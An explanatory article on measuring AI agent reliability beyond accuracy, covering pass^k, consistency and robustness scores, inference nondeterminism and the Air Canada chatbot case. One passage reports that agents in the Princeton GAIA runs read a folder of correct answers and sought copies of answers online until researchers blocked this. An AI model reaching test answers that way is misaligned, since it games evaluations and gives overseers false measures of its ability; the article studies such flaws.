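# Measuring the reliability of language models and AI agents alongside their capability

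## What reliability means and how it differs from capability

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including answers, computer code and instructions to other software. Developers and testers mostly report a system's capability, meaning what it can do, as the percentage of test tasks it completes. Two systems with the same capability can differ greatly in reliability. A reliable system performs consistently from one attempt to the next, keeps working when conditions change a little, gives users some warning of when it will fail, and does limited harm when it fails.

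Most measurement is done with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare systems. Two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench), are important to the study of reliability. Both test agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions over several steps, such as searching the web, running code or editing a database.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 466 research questions that people find easy to understand but tedious to answer. For example, one question is how many participants a 2018 clinical trial on acne had, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (the answer is 90). Every question has a single short answer, so software can score responses by matching text. The questions come in three levels, from those that take at most five steps to those that take arbitrarily many. In 2023, people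 got 92% right, and GPT-4 with plug-ins got 15%.

τ-bench is closer to a job. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built two simulated customer-service desks, one for a shop, with 115 tasks, and one for an airline, with 50. The agent chats with a customer, whom a second language model plays, and has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. In one of the shop tasks the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves more money. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct final state. Here the bottle's return must be the only change, and the agent's messages must include the two sums of money that the customer wanted to know. The agent gets 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

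A language model needs surrounding software, called a scaffold, to browse the web or cancel a booking. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so a score measures the model and the scaffold together. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton University project that runs many agents through common test software, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% on the GAIA benchmark with one scaffold and 57.6% with another. The scaffold may not account for the whole gap, because the higher score comes from a setting with more reasoning. But OpenAI's o4-mini also scored slightly higher with the first scaffold, even though it was on its low reasoning setting there and its high setting with the other.

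A run is one complete attempt by a system at one task. The average success rate, also written as pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Yao and colleagues made it the main measure for comparing agents on τ-bench, although they also proposed a measure of repeated success. Many benchmarks report only this average. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) names five well-known benchmarks for tool-using agents that report only single-run success under ideal conditions.

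### Two agents that both score 60%

Take a benchmark of 100 tasks and two imaginary agents. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks whenever it tries them and never solves the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, every time. After one pass through the benchmark both have a score of about 60%, and nobody could tell from the scores which agent was which. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this contrast to explain why accuracy alone is not enough to judge an agent by. Five runs of each task are enough to tell the two apart:

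| Result of five runs | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All succeed | 60% of tasks | 8% of tasks |
| Some succeed, some fail | none | 91% of tasks |
| All fail | 40% of tasks | 1% of tasks |

(The erratic agent's chance of five successes is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.078. For five failures the sum is the same with 0.4, which gives 0.010.)

The steady agent is much easier to use. Its operator can find the 40 tasks it fails, give those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. An engineer can also reproduce a failure that recurs on every attempt, and so may be able to fix it. The erratic agent may fail at any task, and a success in testing is weak evidence about the next attempt, so someone has to check all of its output. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy,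 and approves it three times and refuses it twice. Treating customers in identical positions differently can damage the airline's reputation and may expose it to legal claims.

This argument holds only if the operator can tell in advance which tasks the steady agent will fail. That is simple on a benchmark, where the same 100 tasks are repeated. In use, a customer's request may resemble some tasks the agent solves and some it doesn't, and the operator can't tell from perfect repeatability on the old tasks whether the agent will solve the new one.

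The erratic agent is the better choice when answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no damage, as when a programmer can run automatic tests on code. Five attempts by the erratic agent will include a success on 99% of tasks, while the steady agent stays at 60%. Yao and colleagues similarly accept the chance of at least one success as a sensible measure for code with good tests, but want success every time for customer service.

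Real agents fall between the two. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools in software products, the model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of runs and succeeded in all three attempts on 58.8% of tasks. A purely erratic agent with the same average would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 40% of tasks, and a perfectly steady one on 73.8%.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A real failure makes it easier to see what an average leaves out. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and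 applied well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

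Suppose the chatbot got 95% of questions right. It might have given every bereaved customer the same wrong answer, in which case one well-chosen test question would have exposed the fault. Or it might have given that answer to one such customer in twenty, and a single test would probably have missed it. No one could tell from the 95% alone which of these had happened, or whether the errors were about baggage sizes or refund terms. The figure also wouldn't have helped the customer, who, as Rivers noted, had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

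Rabanser and colleagues read the case as a failure of reliability. They say the chatbot gave wrong information with high apparent confidence and had no way to pass the question to a better source, and that tests of its confidence would have caught this. These claims go beyond the record. The decision reproduces one answer from one conversation, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It may not have been a language model, and it may have had no measure of confidence to test. The case is better evidence for the narrower point that a company can be liable for a single wrong answer from its chatbot, however accurate the chatbot is on average.

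### The classical definition

Engineers had a definition of reliability long before they had language models. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, gives the standard one for software, which dates from 1991: the probability that a program will run without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. In symbols, if T is the time of the first failure, then the reliability at time t is

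R(t) = P(T > t).

If a system's failures arrive at a constant rate λ, its probability of running for time t without failing is R(t) = e^(−λt). A program that fails on average once in 100 hours has about a 90% chance of running for the next ten hours without failing, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.905.

Figures of this kind are valuable largely because they can be used in further calculations. Lyu's *Introduction* to a 1996 handbook of the field gives the example of a military computer system that had to run for an average of 100 hours before failing. The hardware figures alone gave an average of 125.9 hours. Including the predicted software failures, 2.52 an hour in each of two subsystems, reduced the average to 11.9 minutes.

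Nobody can yet do this calculation for a general-purpose agent. The definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are unsettled for agents.

Lyu defines a failure as the user perceiving that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. This definition can miss cases where an agent delivers the expected service dangerously, or produces a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. τ-bench has this problem even though its rules are written down. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before processing a return, but the score depends on the final database and the content of the agent's messages. An agent that processes the return without asking can therefore still be scored as successful, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

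Engineers call the pattern of use the operational profile. It consists of the operations that a system can carry out and the probability of each. These probabilities are the weights for any overall figure. If an agent succeeds on 90% of rebookings and 40% of refunds, its overall success rate is 75% when seven in ten requests are rebookings, but 55% when seven in ten are refunds. General-purpose agents have no agreed set of weights, because they may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing them.

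An agent's operating conditions keep changing. The services it calls change their formats, the data change, and users change how they write. The agent may also respond differently to identical input.

Lyu mentions an alternative definition of reliability, the number of successful runs divided by the number of all runs, which is close to what benchmarks measure. Under this definition, an average success rate is already a measure of reliability, provided that the tasks and conditions match those of actual use. Lyu sets the definition aside, partly because runs can differ so much in length. For agents, matching actual use is the harder problem. A benchmark contains the tasks its makers thought of, in the proportions they happened to choose, and it usually presents them under better conditions than an agent will meet at work.

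Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as a "working operationalization", meaning quantities that researchers can compute from an agent's behaviour today while the field works out the formal definitions. They point out that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects and acquired its formal models later. This account of the history seems fair. But because the measures are only a working operationalization, a score of 0.85 on their overall scale is not a probability and could not be used in a calculation like Lyu's.

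Rabanser and colleagues also use the word more broadly than engineers do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and makes it one of five attributes of dependability, alongside availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Rabanser and colleagues include safety in reliability but leave out availability and maintainability, which they say depend on the servers and not on how the agent behaves.

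### Four dimensions from aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed the standards of several industries in which failures can kill people and found the same four concerns under different names: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For each, they chose measures that do not automatically improve when accuracy does. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy is about the rate of failures and reliability is about their nature. This distinction fits safety better than robustness, which is measured by comparing success rates under two sets of conditions.

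Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes, actions and costs are when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same input always leads to the same behaviour, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for the digital computers in reactors. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the task stays the same but the wording, tools or conditions change. Aircraft sensors are tested in a similar way, at extreme temperatures, in turbulence and under vibration.

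Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence shows users when it will succeed or fail. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor can go wrong and estimate the probability of each. Aviation sorts failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and sets a target probability for each class. The study borrows from these fields most loosely when it measures predictability. Engineers work out a reactor's failure modes from the outside, whereas the study relies on the agent's own report, after each task, of how confident it is. This is weaker evidence than an engineer's analysis, but ordinary customers of the large AI companies cannot inspect a model's internal workings, and other methods cost more or need special training data.

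An agent is safer the less harm it does when it fails. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and nuclear risk assessments cover radiation doses, health effects and economic cost as well as the frequency of accidents. Rabanser and colleagues use the word "safety" narrowly, for the severity of failures during legitimate work. They do not test how well agents withstand deliberate attacks, or whether an agent's goals agree with human values. They acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well aware of its limits while still pursuing goals its user never intended.

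### The design of the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured all four dimensions on 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026: six from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic. GPT-5.2 counts as two of the six OpenAI models, one with extended reasoning and one without. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 because an earlier check had found errors in them.

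Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions, for 825 runs on GAIA and 130 on the airline tasks. In further rounds, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the data format. They also had a language model check the records of the runs for broken rules.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. The researchers set it to zero, at which a model always picks the most likely next word, for every model that allowed this. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do not offer the setting and ran on their makers' defaults, so the two kinds of model ran under slightly different conditions. Output can vary even at zero because of rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load. But a temperature of zero removes one large source of variation, so the study may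 overstate the reliability of agents that people run at higher temperatures.

The study used one scaffold per benchmark. The GAIA scaffold ran the model in a loop of reasoning, taking an action such as opening a web page or running code, and reading the result. The scaffold for the airline tasks was simpler, showing the model its tools and carrying out its calls. Since the choice of scaffold can change an agent's average score, it may well change its reliability too, and a design with one scaffold per benchmark cannot separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The study did not include commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which come with their own scaffolds.

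The GAIA scaffold also gave agents access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to copies of the answers on the web, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page. The researchers blocked access to the answers and corrected one of their consistency formulas before publishing the final version, so figures from the earlier preprint are out of date. In the tracker's current table, the 15 agents' average success rates run from 16.7% to 80.0%, a range wide enough to show whether reliability rises with capability.

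## Repeating the same task

There are several ways to score an agent from the number of times it succeeds in repeated runs of a task. These methods can rank the same agents quite differently, and one gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time.

### At least one success, or all of them

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level, and pass^k can only fall or stay level. Programmers were already using pass@k for code generation when Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench.

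Testers usually make more attempts than k. Suppose they make n attempts at a task, of which c succeed, and then imagine drawing k of those attempts at random. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(c,k) of these groups contain only successes, and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. The estimates for one task are therefore

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

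If an agent succeeds in four out of five attempts and k is 3, four of the ten possible groups of three attempts contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1. Cubing the observed success rate is simpler, but it gives 0.512 here and overestimates pass^3 on average. The counting formula is right on average but crude for any single task, because with five attempts and k = 3 it can only give a pass^3 of 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 1.

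A few repeats of each task are enough to distinguish an agent that always solves the same 60 tasks in 100 from one that has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Attempts (k) | Steady agent, pass^k and pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Erratic agent, pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

Pass^4 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all four attempts at the same task, not the chance that it serves four customers in a row correctly. If four customers arrive with requests drawn independently from the benchmark, either agent has a 0.6^4, or about 0.13, chance of serving all four correctly. Both agents fail the same share of customers, though the steady agent always fails on the same requests.

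### Scoring consistent outcomes

An agent that never solves a task gets a pass^k of 0 for it, however steadily it fails, so pass^k mixes steadiness with skill. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure steadiness separately. Their score for outcome consistency takes the observed success rate on each task, p, and averages

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The scale is severe in between. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04.

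The score depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers also scores 1, even though Princeton describes the score as measuring whether an agent returns the same final response every time.

A small number of runs makes an erratic agent look better than it is. Consider a task that the agent solves exactly half the time, like a coin flip. Its true consistency is 0, but five runs can't split evenly. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of results, 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two. The expected score is therefore (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. In general, the expected score after n runs is

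(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n

where p is now the true chance of success. The second term is the bias. For a coin flip it is 0.33 after three runs, 0.2 after five and 0.01 after a hundred. The erratic 60% agent, whose true consistency is 0.04, would score about 0.23 on five runs.

Multiplying a score by n, subtracting 1 and dividing by n − 1 removes this bias. Princeton's researchers left the bias in because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed, not estimate a hypothetical population. That is reasonable for a description, but someone deciding whether to use an agent cares about the next run. Leaving the bias in also means that a score from three runs isn't comparable with a score from five.

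The present formula replaced a faulty one after four readers independently noticed the mistake. The preprint's formula divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at the observed success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a whole population. When five pass-or-fail runs include both passes and failures, the sample variance is always 1.25 times p(1 − p). Every such task therefore scored −0.25, which the software raised to 0, so a task with four successes in five scored the same as one with three.

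The repair required changing the divisor as well as the variance. Princeton attributes the mistake to the choice of variance, but the ordinary variance is exactly p(1 − p), and dividing it by itself would still have given every mixed task 0. The new divisor is 1/4, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

### The route and the cost

Two runs can reach the same result through different sequences of steps. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fulfils orders and checks the stock sometimes before charging the card and sometimes after. Either order works if nothing interrupts it. If the system goes down between the two steps, a customer whose card was charged first has paid for something that may not be in stock, while a customer whose order began with the stock check has paid nothing. An agent that varies its steps is also harder to audit.

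Trajectory consistency compares the runs of a task in pairs, in two ways. One looks at the mix of actions. It turns each run into a set of proportions, such as 50% searches and 50% page views, and measures how far apart the two sets are. If P and Q are the proportions in the two runs and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the types of action. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence.

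The other comparison accounts for the order of actions. It takes the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. "Check stock, charge card, ship" and "charge card, check stock, ship" contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on the first comparison. They score only 0.33 on the second, because turning one into the other takes two replacements and each sequence has three actions.

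Resource consistency is about how much a run costs, in money and otherwise. For each resource, the standard deviation across the runs is divided by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, or CV. The score is

e^(−average CV).

A task scores 1 if every run uses the same amount of a resource, and 0.61 if the standard deviation across runs is half the mean. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page lists the resources as money, time, calls to the model's API, number of actions, errors and the delay per call.

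That page and the paper calculate some scores differently. To score the mix of actions, the page takes the square root of the divergence, which the paper's formula does not do, and this makes the page's score stricter. The paper describes resource consistency as covering only successful runs, while the page also includes failed ones. Such choices could change the scores noticeably, so the figures are more useful for comparing agents within the study than as absolute measurements. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally.

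### Why identical requests get different answers

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

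The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because rounding drops the 0.1 in the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

Rounding can't be the full explanation, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. He showed that the order changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. Many engineers had assumed that it varied because a graphics chip adds up its cores' results in whatever order they finish, but He found that the calculations behind a model's output normally avoid this. With a small batch there are more cores than requests, so the software may split one long sum between several cores. With a large batch each core can do a whole sum by itself. This changes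 the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can be enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

He rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions stayed the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely available program for running models.

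In the Feynman test, the first difference between the answers was harmless, since Queens is in New York City. Variation can do more damage when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and version of the chips changed models' responses. In reasoning models, small early rounding differences led to different lines of reasoning and affected accuracy.

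Rabanser and colleagues chose their temperature setting to leave only this kind of variation, but they couldn't fully isolate it. The reasoning models ran at their default settings, the agents on GAIA used the live web, and the simulated customer in τ-bench can word things differently from run to run.

Removing all this variation would raise an agent's consistency scores without necessarily making it more reliable. If engineers did this for the erratic 60% agent, each task would come out the same way on every exact repeat, so pass^4 would rise from 0.13 to about 0.60 and outcome consistency would rise to 1. The agent would still solve only about 60 tasks in 100, and which 60 would depend on the precise input. A customer who added "please" to a request might get the opposite result, and the operator would be no better able to predict it.

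Such an agent is more repeatable, which makes its failures easier to debug. But two airline customers with the same claim rarely type the same words, so this repeatability doesn't guarantee them equal treatment. It also makes the test less informative, because five runs of a fully deterministic agent on the same wording provide no more information than one. Testers would have to vary the wording to learn more.

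### What the repeated runs found

The faulty formula gave 1 to each task on which all the runs agreed and 0 to every other task, so an agent's old score is the share of tasks on which its runs all agreed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which predates the correction, lists 13 agents with scores from 0.31 to 0.77. These scores mean that the most consistent agent got the same result in all five runs on 20 of the 26 airline tasks, while the least consistent did so on 8.

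With the corrected formula, Princeton's 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 for outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks. The highest-scoring agent gave mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks, and the lowest-scoring agent on between 47% and 70%, depending on how the mixed results split. Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models, and that seems right even for the best of them when they work unsupervised.

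They also report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so it varies more between runs. For outcomes, low success rates probably explain part of this more simply, because an agent that nearly always fails has little room to be inconsistent. An agent with an average success rate of A cannot have an outcome consistency below (2A − 1)². The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA includes an agent that solves only 12.9% of tasks but scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, equal to the best score. It could not have scored below 0.55, whereas an agent with a 50% success rate could score as low as 0.

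This floor changes some comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, succeeds in 20.5% of its runs on the airline tasks and scores 0.761 for outcome consistency, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. The much newer GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning, succeeds in 60.3% and scores 0.795. Its improvement in consistency is larger than the raw scores show, because Haiku's score could not have gone below 0.35, while GPT-5.2's could have gone down to 0.04. Haiku's score fell 37% of the way from a perfect 1 to its floor, and GPT-5.2's fell 21%.

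The four most accurate agents in Princeton's current table also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeds in 16.7% of runs, has the fifth highest score, 0.80. The ten agents in between show no clear pattern. Outcome consistency therefore seems to improve at the very top of the accuracy range, so the claim that it has made little progress is less secure than it was when the faulty formula counted every mixed task as 0.

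Agents choose similar actions each time but take them in a different order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Scores for the mix of actions run from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for the order from 0.58 to 0.78. Part of this gap is built into the measures, because changing the mix of actions lowers both scores, while reordering the same actions lowers only the score for order. Some of the reordering must also be harmless, as when an agent looks up two facts in either order, but the measure penalizes it as much as charging a card too early.

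Resource consistency ranges from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of roughly 21% to 39% of the mean. Scores are lower on GAIA than on the airline tasks, falling as low as 0.54, probably because an agent on the open web can reach the same fact by a short route or a very long one. The Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on GAIA's harder questions, and most models' costs were less predictable on those questions. A budget based on the average cost of a run will therefore sometimes be far off.

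Pass-or-fail scores don't show whether an agent's failures resemble each other. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a blog post by Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, examines tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In about 74% of these cases, every failing run got the same field wrong in the same way. If this holds more widely, an erratic agent may be easier to repair than its scores would lead one to expect, because its failures on a task often share one mistake. Toloka also found that newer versions and higher reasoning settings mostly fixed the tasks with mixed results. After an upgrade, models still failed between 93% and 99% of the tasks they had always failed before.

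### τ-bench in 2024 and since

The first pass^k results came from τ-bench itself. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and about 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that such agents were fragile, and the drop brought the measure to wider attention. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task would have had a pass^8 of only about 2%, so GPT-4o was solving a fair number of tasks almost every time.

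The simulated customer's wording varied between attempts, so the 25% reflects both randomness inside the agent and how well GPT-4o handled different phrasings of the same request. The figure is more useful for a customer-service agent as a result, but it measures consistency and robustness together.

Later versions of the benchmark have kept pass^k. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a simulated bank, where the agent has to find the rules and some of its own tools in a collection of 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the bank's 97 tasks to study agents that learn from feedback while they work. It interprets pass^k differently because such an agent changes between attempts. If the agent fails a task twice, learns from the feedback and then succeeds three times, its outcome consistency is only 0.04, even though its operator would want it to improve this way.

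Reports on newer models often give only the average score. For example, on 29 October 2026, the *τ²-Bench Airline* page of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first. The model scored 79.9% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. This is not a pass^k score, so it doesn't show how many tasks the model would solve every time.

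Princeton publishes enough data to work out recent pass^k figures for the original airline tasks, excluding the 24 faulty ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. The paper describes five runs of each task, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs comes to 79.5%. The figures fit three runs of each task, with 62 successes out of 78. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for consistency, so an overall consistency of 0.829 means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results. Those five tasks account for between 5 and 10 of the successes. The rest come from tasks solved on all three attempts, so their number must be a multiple of three, which means GPT-5.5 solved either 18 or 19 tasks every time. The same calculation works for GPT-5.2, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's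 *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page.

| Model | Average success | All three attempts (pass^3) | At least one of three (pass@3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 69% or 73% | 88% or 92% |
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 60.3% | 46% or 50% | 69% or 73% |

GPT-5.2, a real agent that scores about 60%, is much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, whose pass^3 would be 22%. GPT-5.5 loses 6 to 10 percentage points when it has to succeed three times instead of once. Kimi-K3 lost 15 points on E-Bench, though on different tasks. With only 26 tasks, one task moves these figures by about four points, so small differences between models mean little.

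Neither model's result can be compared with GPT-4o's 35% on the airline tasks, because those included the faulty tasks. A pass^3 near 70% would still be a poor basis for leaving an agent unsupervised with customers, since GPT-5.5 failed at least once in three attempts on roughly three tasks in ten.

### When variety is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ten ideas every time, and a researcher who is stuck may want an agent to try a different approach on each run. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, and say users should interpret the scores according to their needs, giving less weight to any measure that conflicts with those needs or leaving it out. They add that an agent with several ways of solving a problem may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and that training a model to be consistent could discourage the exploration it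 needs to find new strategies.

The objection applies most strongly to trajectory consistency, which lowers an agent's score for taking a different route even when every route works. It applies much less to outcome consistency. Users of a brainstorming tool, for example, want varied ideas of steady quality, and a tool that produces ten good, different ideas on every run scores 1 because every run succeeds.

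In exploratory work, variation in quality is also acceptable if good results are easy to recognise, and pass@k is then the right measure. For example, a mathematician with a program that checks proofs needs only one correct proof from several attempts.

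## Changing the wording, the tools and the conditions

Testers have to introduce a new wording, a failing tool or a changed data format on purpose to learn how an agent copes with it, because repeating an identical task doesn't show this. They keep the task itself the same and measure how often the agent still succeeds.

### Three kinds of change

Rabanser and colleagues tested their 15 models under three kinds of change. To test prompt robustness, they used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, since an agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. To test fault robustness, they made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 0.2, using errors in the service, the login or the tool call. A robust agent tries again or finds another way to complete the task. To test environment robustness, they changed the tools' naming conventions and the format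 of data and replies. Such changes include renaming a parameter, writing dates differently and reordering the fields in a database's answer.

The score for each is

R = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before the change, 1)

so an agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9, and an agent that improves scores 1. Overall robustness is the plain average of the three scores.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tested with faults and format changes. Their scores varied widely when instructions were paraphrased, and the newest models did only modestly better. On GAIA, performance was no more fragile on harder questions than on easier ones. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models recover from real technical failures but still have trouble with rephrased instructions.

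One possible explanation is that a failed tool call usually produces an error message, so the agent can detect the problem, while a rephrased instruction comes with no such warning. The comparison is also uneven, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of a 0.2 fault rate with that of a paraphrase. A higher fault rate or gentler paraphrases might have reversed the finding.

Paraphrases can also change the task by accident. The answer to GAIA's question about the acne trial is the number of participants listed on one particular website. If a paraphrase left out the website, the right answer could change, and the agent would lose marks for a fault in the rewording. On the airline tasks, the simulated customer's wording varies even without paraphrasing, so the "before" figure already includes some of the harm from awkward wording.

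### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose engineers removed the random variation from the erratic 60% agent described earlier, so that only a new wording could change its result. It solves about 60 of 100 tasks as originally worded and about 60 after a paraphrase, so its prompt robustness, the ratio of the two averages, is about 1. But it solves only about 36 tasks with both wordings. After the paraphrase, it fails about 24 tasks it had solved and solves about 24 it had failed. To a user, this agent is extremely sensitive to wording, but the ratio doesn't show it because the losses and gains cancel out. Testers would have to count the tasks whose result changed.

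The ratio can also be the same for very different losses. An agent whose success rate falls from 20% to 18% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 90% to 81%. The weak agent's failures rise from 80 in 100 to 82, which its operator would barely notice. The strong agent's failures rise from 10 to 19, which almost doubles the work of the staff who correct them.

Averaging over five paraphrases loses more detail. If four wordings do no harm and the fifth halves the success rate, the score is 0.9, the same as if every wording reduced the success rate by a tenth. An operator could fix the single bad wording once someone found it. Averaging the three robustness scores has a similar effect. An agent with perfect scores for faults and formats and 0.7 for paraphrases gets 0.9 overall.

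Capping the score at 1 sensibly stops a lucky round from pushing it higher, but bad luck can still lower it. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt and makes 130 runs before a change and 130 after. If the change has no effect, the agent will still score about 0.96 on average, so a small shortfall from 1 is weak evidence of fragility. The cap also hides real improvements, which matter because an agent that does better with reworded instructions may have had unclear instructions to begin with.

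### Whether the faults were too mild

When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, either the models are very good or the test is easy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they tested cover only some of those agents meet in practice, and they call for better benchmarks for testing such changes.

Some arithmetic shows what a high score for faults might mean. Suppose each tool call fails with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others, and a task needs ten successful calls. How often the agent gets through depends on how many times it retries a failed call:

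| Retries allowed per call | Runs that get through all ten calls |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

On these assumptions, an agent that gave up at the first error would lose most of its successes, so a score near 1 requires persistence. It doesn't require any judgement about what went wrong, because an agent that repeats every failed call three times does almost perfectly. If the fault rate of 0.2 applied to whole runs instead of single calls, the test would be even easier, since an agent that gave up at every fault would keep 80% of its successes.

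Retrying doesn't fix many real failures. If a booking system is down for an hour, every retry during that hour will fail, and the agent should stop and tell the customer. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, retrying may charge the customer twice. Worst of all, a tool may return old or incomplete data with no error message. A high score on faults that clear up by themselves is little evidence of how well an agent handles any of these failures.

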